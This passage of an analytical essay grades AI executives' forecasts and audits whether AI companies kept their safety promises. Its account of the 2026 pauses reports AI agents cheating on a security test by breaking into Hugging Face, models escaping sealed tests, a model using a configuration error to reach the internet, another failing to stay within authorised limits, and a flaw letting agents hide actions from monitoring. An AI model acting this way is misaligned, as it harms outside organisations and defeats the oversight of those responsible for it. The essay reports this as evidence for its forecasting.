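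The deadline for the first part was therefore 10 September 2025 at the latest. But Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, or whether throwaway scripts counted as much as code in finished products. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, chose the reading most favourable to Amodei and considered only Anthropic. He counted *merged* code, the lines that engineers accept into a shared codebase. From public remarks and conversations with Anthropic employees, he estimated in October 2025 that AI was writing about half of it. A minority of teams had reached 90%, and the company as a whole might have been close to 90% if scripts run only once were included.

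Later figures suggest that the prediction was too early but not absurd. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic would probably have said so if the share had passed 90%, which suggests that it had not yet reached Amodei's number fourteen months after he gave it. Greenblatt had expected it to take nine to fifteen months, so he may have been a little early too.

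Google was further behind. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI-generated share of new code at well over 30% in April 2025, about 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Keenable's compiler graded Amodei's prediction against a figure of 25–30% for large technology companies, which was roughly Google's level when he made the prediction but below Google's level by his deadline. When The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20–25% of the code that reached production across the industry. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but no other industry-wide figure from the time is close to 90%.

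The twelve-month part is harder to judge because of the word "may". *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, January 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. Cherny is far from a typical programmer. Still, the blogger John Gruber, who had saved the prediction expecting to laugh at it a year later, decided in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei was wrong only in putting it too glibly.

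Greenblatt also tried to measure how wrong the forecast was. If "three to six months" meant that Amodei's best guess was about four and a half, he was giving roughly a 65% chance to success within six months and 35% to failure, which is what happened. Under one common scoring rule, a forecaster loses one *bit* each time the probability they gave to the true outcome halves. Someone who had put 75% on failure would have beaten Amodei by log₂(0.75/0.35), or about 1.1 bits. That is a clear but ordinary loss, since Amodei gave the true outcome a little under half the probability that the other forecaster did.

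Amodei's later statements are more worrying for anyone who relies on his account of events. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether the model was writing 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but not uniformly. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East repeated the first answer in its headline, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Greenblatt concluded that Amodei's offhand remarks about his own company deserve little trust, though he did believe precise figures in Anthropic's technical documents. Amodei also said that the teams where AI wrote 90% of the code were roughly ten times as productive, while Greenblatt guessed that the gain was less than double, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that nobody needed much.

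### Agents in the workforce

Sam Altman wrote in *Reflections* in January 2025 that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps on its own. The words "may" and "first" both hedge the prediction, and a single agent doing useful work would fulfill the part about joining the workforce.

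OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, offered better tests, such as filling in forms and booking hotels. The computer scientist Cal Newport used these in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* and judged that the forecast had failed. Agents had become good at programming, but no comparable agents had appeared for other office work. In one example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website, and failed. AI Forecast Ledger also marks the prediction as missed.

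A fairer grade for Altman's prediction is "on time" for programming and "late" for everything else. Companies that write software changed how they worked in 2025, but the prediction was about companies in general, and there is little sign that agents had materially changed their output by December.

Altman has also made forecasts that went better. In June 2025, he predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026. In January 2026, mathematicians accepted an almost entirely AI-produced proof of a problem posed by Paul Erdős, which seems enough to count the forecast as correct. People who keep lists of failed predictions quote his sentence about agents far more often than this one.

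### Elon Musk's dates

In March 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI forecasts every year, marks this "mostly false" in *2025 in AI predictions*, noting that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to judge. By then AI systems beat almost everyone at some kinds of mathematics but failed at errands that most adults can manage. "Smarter than any single human" usually implies better across the board, and by that standard the forecast was wrong. If "probably" meant 70%, the forecast's Brier score is 0.49.

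Musk then moved the date. In 2025 he said that "digital superintelligence", which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, might come that year and otherwise "next year for sure". This prediction was stronger and more confident than his earlier one, and its deadline was the end of 2026.

His record on self-driving cars is longer. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, without anyone touching the controls. In April 2019 he was very confident that Tesla would have driverless taxis in 2020, and expected more than a million cars to be capable of the job. The first widely noticed coast-to-coast trip without an intervention came at the end of 2025, eight years late, with the car's owner supervising from the driver's seat.

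Musk did better with the forecast he made closest to the event. According to Keenable's entry, he promised a taxi service in Austin with nobody in the car on 22 June 2025, and the cars went out that day with safety staff aboard. He had called the date tentative, but he had told investors in January that the service would start in June with no one in the cars. Tesla began removing the staff from a small number of its Austin taxis in January 2026, about seven months after the June date.

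A forecaster should treat these predictions as a series. Someone who predicts every year that cars will drive themselves next year will eventually be right, but the correct prediction will be no more informative than the others. The series shows that Musk says "next year" both for events one year away and for events eight years away.

### A target the company marked itself

Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He called these internal goals and said the company might totally fail to meet them. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements".

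The company defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It supports the claim with internal figures. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by the people in its research organisation. Agents also succeeded more often than in January at several levels of difficulty, with another AI system judging success. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

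These figures support a narrower claim than the announcement made. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-days measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not whether they could replace three researchers. The intervention rate covers tasks that take less than a day, but the definition mentions tasks that take several days. Human interns also need a lot of help, so frequent interventions don't disqualify the system. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks.

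OpenAI met its goal on time, but only by its own test. It chose the goal, the definition, the measurements and the examiner, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks. The claim may still be true, and OpenAI did volunteer the unflattering intervention rate and say that its methods were preliminary. But the result deserves less weight as a successful forecast than one that outsiders could have checked, and OpenAI should publish its test for the 2028 researcher now.

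### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Newspapers often shortened his warning to a prediction that half of the jobs would go. Because he said "could", the warning can't be refuted outright, but a forecaster can still compare the data with what should be happening if he is right.

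The job losses Amodei predicted have not shown up in the unemployment rate so far. The American rate was 4.2% when he made the prediction and still below 4.5% in early 2026. In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations in the United States had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when computers and the internet spread. They also found that some of the change had begun before the release.

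The evidence is less comforting for young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In their first paper, in August 2025, they reported that employment in this group had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed workers. A year later, they put the gap at 19% in an update whose title began "No Widespread Displacement". Older workers in the same occupations had fared much better. The researchers compared workers within the same companies to rule out shrinking firms as the cause, but critics still suspect that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom explain part of the gap.

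It is tempting to set the 19% beside Amodei's 50%. If half of entry-level office jobs vanished at a steady rate over five years, the loss after fifteen months, in August 2026, would be

1 − 0.5^(15/60) ≈ 16%

The Stanford figure measures something different from the decline Amodei warned about, although it looks on schedule. It covers only the most exposed occupations and describes a gap between two groups rather than a number of jobs lost. That gap had been building since 2022, two and a half years before the warning. Entry-level office work as a whole has fallen by much less than 16%. The decline also need not be steady to reach 50%, and Amodei may expect most of the losses late in the forecast period.

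Layoff counts are even less conclusive. In *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*, Thubron reported in spring 2026 that technology companies had cut more than 115,000 jobs since January, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Companies reportedly linked many of the cuts to AI, but these include people dismissed to free up money for data centres. The AI boom caused those dismissals, but not because software took over the work. Executives may also prefer blaming AI to admitting that they hired too many people.

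So the warning remains open, and its earliest and most alarming version, in which the change took only a year, did not happen.

### Altman's concession

On 26 May 2026 Altman told a banking conference in Sydney by video link that he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology since ChatGPT's launch but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was delighted to be wrong. He gave no figures, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026).

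He based his explanation on his own experience with messages. He had let an AI reply in his name, with a note saying so, and found that he and other people cared about hearing from a person. He went back to answering some messages himself and decided that many jobs have a human part that AI won't replace. This is a plausible reason why some jobs will last, but a chief executive's messages are a poor guide to the work of a junior accountant, who may never have met their clients.

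Altman's concession is hard to grade because he hadn't given a dated forecast of job losses to compare it with. In *The Gentle Singularity* he had written of "whole classes of jobs going away" without saying when, and in the same sentence he expected the world to grow rich fast enough to afford new policies. He also told the Sydney audience that the danger might still materialise.

The timing made some people suspicious, since a company about to sell shares to the public has an obvious interest in not being known for putting people out of work. Reuters had reported that OpenAI was preparing to file confidentially for a share sale and might seek a valuation of $1 trillion. Amodei's tone was also changing as Anthropic moved towards its own listing, and Thubron noticed that he now talked about enormous productivity gains.

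However, by May 2026 the labour data gave anyone who had sincerely expected heavy job losses by then good reason to admit the mistake. Both explanations make the concession likely, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them. The investors' interests are also less clear than they look. An AI company may profit most if its customers pay for software instead of salaries, so an executive who only wanted a high share price might have kept predicting mass replacement and called it an opportunity.

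In Amodei's case, the change is smaller than it seems. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he had already argued that AI would make programmers more productive while small parts of the job still needed a human, and that it would later take over those parts too. Talk of productivity fits the first stage of that account. If the share sale made him hold back, it did so only about jobs, because he kept giving other warnings that were awkward for a sale, including the one about a swarm of agents taking over the internet, which he issued two months before Anthropic's listing.

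If youth employment keeps falling, the two men's later statements will be better evidence. Altman should become more pessimistic if his optimism depends on the data, but he should find another reason to stay optimistic if it depends on the share price.

### Is there a pattern?

Altman's summary suggests that forecasts of what AI can do are a little early, while forecasts of its effects on society are off by much more. The cases so far give this some support.

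| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 at the latest | Late; over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 |
| Altman: first agents change companies' output | End of 2025 | On time in programming, late elsewhere |
| Altman: AI finds novel insights | End of 2026 | On time |
| OpenAI: automated research intern | September 2026 | On time, by its own test |
| Musk: AI smarter than any person | End of 2025 | Not reached by then |
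| Musk: driverless taxis in Austin | June 2025 | About seven months late |
| Musk: hands-off drive across America | End of 2017 | About eight years late, under supervision |
| Amodei: half of entry-level office jobs gone | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open |

Amodei takes a view much like Altman's. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That accuracy is impressive for a forecast made ten years ahead, but an error of a year or two is several times the length of a three-to-six-month forecast.

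Self-driving cars don't fit the rule. Musk's prediction of when a car could cross a continent unaided was about capability, and it was wrong by eight years. Self-driving cars have to work in the physical world and be reliable enough to trust with a life, while a program that writes bad code can usually try again. The predictions with small errors were mostly about tasks done on a screen.

The other half of the rule also has exceptions. Ajeya Cotra, whose brain-based model of AGI timelines is mentioned above, registered forecasts in December 2024 and scored them a year later on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about AI's results on standard tests and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. Cotra isn't an executive, but revenue is surely an economic effect, and it exceeded her forecast. Companies can buy AI subscriptions within a week, but dismissing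 staff and reorganising the work takes longer, for the same reasons that factories took decades to benefit from electric motors.

Some of the apparent difference may also come from how people interpret the forecasts. A compiler of failed predictions, jakecuth (2026), suggests that forecasters usually have a technical milestone in mind, while the public hears a promise of everyday use. For example, an engineer who says that agents will join the workforce may be thinking of a successful demonstration, while an office worker who hears this thinks of new colleagues. The two can then disagree about whether the forecast came true.

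A more careful version of the rule would be that AI executives tend to be months early about what software will do on a screen, years early about machines in the physical world, and too early about changes that require many other organisations to act. The last part rests on very little, since the most important social forecast has more than three years to run. Several others will help to test it:

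- Musk's digital superintelligence was due by the end of 2026.
- Anthropic's March 2025 forecast to the US government, of AI able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, falls due by early 2027.
- In the same month, Amodei gave a longer range for much the same thing on stage: two years, three, "maybe four", with 70 or 80 percent confidence.
- OpenAI's automated researcher is due in March 2028.
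- Altman expects developers to build AGI before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029.

The two forecasts from Anthropic show why a grader should record every version of a forecast. If such a system appears in 2028, the company's letter will have been wrong about the timing and its chief executive's remark will have been right. His forecast is the better one to score because it includes a probability. Using 75%, the middle of his range, gives a Brier score of about 0.06 if the event happens by March 2029 and 0.56 if it doesn't.

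### Executives in other industries

Executives are overconfident even when they have nothing to sell, so a missed date isn't necessarily evidence of hype. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey studied this overconfidence in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), using ten years of quarterly surveys of American finance chiefs. Each respondent predicted the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. They also gave a low and a high figure, with a 10% chance that the return would fall below the low one and a 10% chance that it would exceed the high one. If they were well calibrated, the actual return should have landed between the two figures 80% of the time.

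The stock market's actual return fell within the finance chiefs' ranges 36% of the time, across more than 13,300 forecasts. They widened their ranges when markets became turbulent, but not nearly enough, and their calibration was worst in those periods. Those who gave narrow ranges for the stock market tended to do the same for their own companies' prospects, and their companies invested and borrowed more.

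The forecasts weren't independent, because a single crash made thousands of them wrong at once, and the surveys covered a decade with two severe market falls. Even so, 36% is far below 80%, and finance chiefs had nothing to gain from impressing the researchers with a narrow range. AI executives would therefore probably miss many of their dates even if they never had to raise money.

The study's results also suggest that, if forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the finance chiefs' ranges would have had to be about 2.7 times as wide to capture 80% of outcomes. A range that captures 80% extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle, while one that captures only 36%, as theirs did, extends 0.47, and 1.28/0.47 is about 2.7.

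Widening Amodei's three to six months in this way, treating it as an 80% range, gives roughly two weeks to eight and a half months. After fourteen months, AI apparently still wasn't writing 90% of Anthropic's code. His range was therefore centred too early as well as too narrow, and the same is true of Musk's prediction of a cross-country drive. Someone who hears a date from the head of an AI company should allow for both errors by moving the date later and then widening the range around it. How far to move it depends on the speaker and the subject. For a new product that runs on a screen, the record so far suggests a year or so rather than a decade.

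## Whether companies did what their leaders said they would

Forecasters care about executives' motives mainly because motives seem to predict conduct. Those who expect a company to hold back a dangerous model because its chief executive fears that AI could cause a disaster are assuming that the chief executive can act on that fear despite pressure from rivals, investors and governments to release the model.

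A small calculation shows how much depends on that premise. Say a forecaster is 80% sure that a leader means a promise to stop, thinks that a sincere leader would manage to keep it half the time, and gives a 10% chance that an insincere one would stop anyway. The chance of a stop is then

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%

Certainty that the leader is sincere raises the probability that the company does what the leader said to only 50%, while certainty that a sincere leader would get their way raises it to 82%. With these numbers, whether AI executives could carry out what they say matters more than whether they mean it, which is what people usually argue about.

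Formal authority over a company doesn't determine whether it does what its leaders said it would. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was back within five days.

### Character and incentives

When a company's leader fears the technology it is building, a forecaster who predicts from character expects the company to stop and accept the loss, while one who predicts from incentives expects it to continue and justify doing so. Both expect caution when it is also profitable, so only cases where caution and profit conflict can show which method works better.

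Psychologists have long suspected that people rely too much on character when predicting what someone will do. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students across a campus, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Some students were on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan, but they were not significantly more likely to help. The experiment was small, but the students' situation resembles that of an executive who has written an essay about safety and is behind schedule.

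Despite competition, even a cynical company has reasons to slow down, since it may face lawsuits and lose customers if its AI breaks into someone else's computers. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

### Audits of the White House promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

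OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, and the average was about 53%. The results for individual promises are more useful to forecasters.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report uses for which the models are unsuitable | 15 of 16 |
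| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share information with governments | 2 of 16 |
| Test models for all the risks the commitments name | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them. Companies did much worse at protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this. These results roughly fit the companies' incentives, except that companies averaged only 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, even though such rewards are cheap and work better when more people know about them.

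As an estimate of how likely an AI company is to keep a promise, 53% could be too low or too high. It could be too low because a company can guard its model weights well and have good reason not to publish how. It could be too high because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable first step. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio, but many of them got those marks because they don't make either. The audit also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, since they might have done the same things anyway.

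The paper scores companies carefully but makes a small mistake, giving the average for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure is impossible, because only five companies scored above zero and none of them met more than two of the three indicators, so the average can be at most about 21%.

### Trackers of the Seoul promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more joined by the following February. The companies also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

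Whether companies published their frameworks is the easiest part to check. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. A March copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows eleven published frameworks, one of them a draft. By late 2025 there were twenty signatories, and eight of them, including all three Chinese companies, still had no published framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). So about 60% had kept the promise to publish, some of them late.

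A published framework may still promise very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria that drew on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%, and a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. These scores measure how good the promises are, not how often companies break them. But Stelling and colleagues also found many commitments too vague to predict a company's decisions or to check afterwards whether it had kept them. Legislators increasingly build on these frameworks, and a law that makes a company follow its own framework will be weak if the framework is weak.

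Outsiders know least about whether companies follow their written commitments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes this as often unclear and proposes that independent reviewers check. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had by then promised to commission such reviews. Outsiders can't verify even a precise numerical pledge without access to company records. OpenAI had pledged at least 20% of its computing power to safety work, and its former safety researcher Jan Leike claimed that it hadn't delivered. Altman responded by repeating the pledge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* (2024).

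### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the central commitment was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't have adequate safeguards ready before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Few promises in the industry were as specific about the condition and the action, though Anthropic itself would judge whether the condition applied.

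The first promise Anthropic failed to fully keep was a smaller one, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In 2023, the company had said it would define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third, but it had not fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and that it did define the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. It had not published the detailed warning signs it once promised. The change appeared in a marked-up PDF but not in the main version history.

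On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", NDTV reported in *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of planned safety work. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more open to scrutiny.

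A board member said Anthropic no longer wanted to tie itself to the mast, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Odysseus had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens, even when he wanted to. Anthropic was never bound in that way, because it could always change its safety restrictions by publishing a new version. It lists seven revisions between October 2024 and May 2026.

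In the same week, Amodei faced a Friday deadline from US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to allow unrestricted military use of Anthropic's models or lose a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then applied the supply-chain label. The Pentagon's demand concerned military use, and Kaplan gave competition as the reason for changing the pause pledge, although NDTV's headline links the change to the dispute. The two decisions suggest that Anthropic's leaders would accept a serious loss for a principle but not the risk of falling behind competitors.

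The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted earlier as thezvi, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word. He said many now expected it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with business. Events tested that expectation within six months.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also escaped from tests that should have been sealed off and entered outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published at the end of August, reported that the company then halted external security evaluations and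 paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its new policy did not require it to do this while rivals were close.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two causes, the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the level OpenAI calls Critical in cybersecurity. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI had promised safeguards before release for models at the High level, and during development as well for models at the Critical level. A forecaster who had read it could have predicted that OpenAI would hold back some of the work on Astra.

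OpenAI said it might relax its own safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risk had changed and announcing what it was doing (Liberal.gr, *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας*, 2025). The Seoul promise had no exception for competition.

OpenAI reported that the August measures brought significant expense and research delays, and estimated that closer monitoring added 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. This is only weak evidence of concern, though, because even an indifferent company would want better security after a break-in.

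In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. The agents found several, including previously unknown flaws in common software. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and Redwood Research later disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had also found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security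 overhaul* (2026).

The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This decision is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses, because OpenAI acted on test results rather than after an accident, and gave up a product it could have sold. But few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have made the same decision for commercial reasons alone.

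Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that month that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. The statement and the delay are consistent if he thinks each company can look after its own products. His doubts about a general slowdown didn't mean that Meta wouldn't delay anything. The explanation for the delay is Zuckerberg's own, and products are delayed for many reasons.

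### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators access like that of employees, and Altman made nearly the same promise for OpenAI that day. Their companies were competing for the same customers.

Anthropic was the first to act, naming the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide pointed out that Anthropic pays for this work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company. On 15 October Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR. Six METR employees now had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level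 access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic had since become more flexible.

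OpenAI took until 16 November. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors, each with a different task:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, to check whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.
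- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Safety researchers immediately compared this with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI approves many of the assessors' staff. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower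 than METR had proposed.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work, but concluded that their access was nothing like an employee's. He also noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A month earlier, OpenAI had fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak, one of those fired, later called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise".

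ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in late September. OpenAI may have kept its word by that looser standard, but so far it hasn't met Altman's.

Competition alone can't easily explain why the two companies differed, because both faced it. Amodei's character might explain it, but so might their incentives. The idea was Amodei's, so he had more reputation at stake, and Anthropic was about to sell shares partly on its reputation for caution. OpenAI had more to fear from what outsiders might find. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

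### Which forecaster did better

The table compares a forecaster who took the latest relevant statement at face value with one who ignored all statements and assumed that no company would let a rival get ahead.

| Case | Forecast from the statement | Forecast from competition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pause pledge | Keeps it | Drops it when rivals are close | Dropped it |
| Anthropic in summer 2026 | Keeps training without a clear lead | Keeps training | Paused some training for weeks |
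| OpenAI and Astra's cyber risk | Holds work back | Keeps training | Paused for two weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Holds it back | Releases it | Shelved it |
| Meta's Muse model | No delay | No delay | Delayed it |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Employee-like access | As little access as possible | Close to the pledge, for METR |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Employee-like access | As little access as possible | Real but limited access |

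The first forecaster was right in three of the seven cases, and the second in one, or two if OpenAI's scheme counts as minimal. But these cases are well known, and a pause is more likely to make news than an ordinary week of training. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, so a daily prediction from January to November that OpenAI would train its newest models would have been right more than 90% of the time.

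Forecasts based on competition were right about how soon companies would start again, but the pauses refute the claim that AI companies will never stop while their rivals continue. The pauses still give little reason to trust the original promises, because most followed an accident and ended once the company had fixed the problems it knew about. Anthropic and OpenAI also slowed down in the same summer, so each lost less ground than it would have alone. We don't yet know what either would do if its own test results warranted a long halt while a rival kept going.

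A better test began on 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares started trading. Amodei announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can still train models and use them itself during such a pause. Amodei also proposed laws that would require embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI can build AI, two of the principles that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Such laws would make it easier for a leader to keep a promise, because rivals would have to do the same.

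Anthropic also plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It will be easy to check whether the company meets that deadline. The release pause will be more informative if a competitor launches a comparable model and begins to take Anthropic's customers, because forecasters who rely on Amodei's words would then make different predictions from those who rely on competition.

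## Putting precedent and motive together into a scenario

Forecasting whether a company will keep a promise means predicting one decision, but larger forecasts about AI depend on many decisions by companies, customers and governments, each of which changes the options for the next. In a scenario, the forecaster links these decisions, using motives and precedents to guess what each party would do.

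### How the parts fit together

AI 2027, a story that five forecasters published in April 2025, has the usual construction. In *The AI 2027 Report* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), they list their materials as extrapolated trends, war games, comments from experts, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. The story has five parts:

- *starting facts*: what AI agents could do in early 2025 and how fast computing power was growing;
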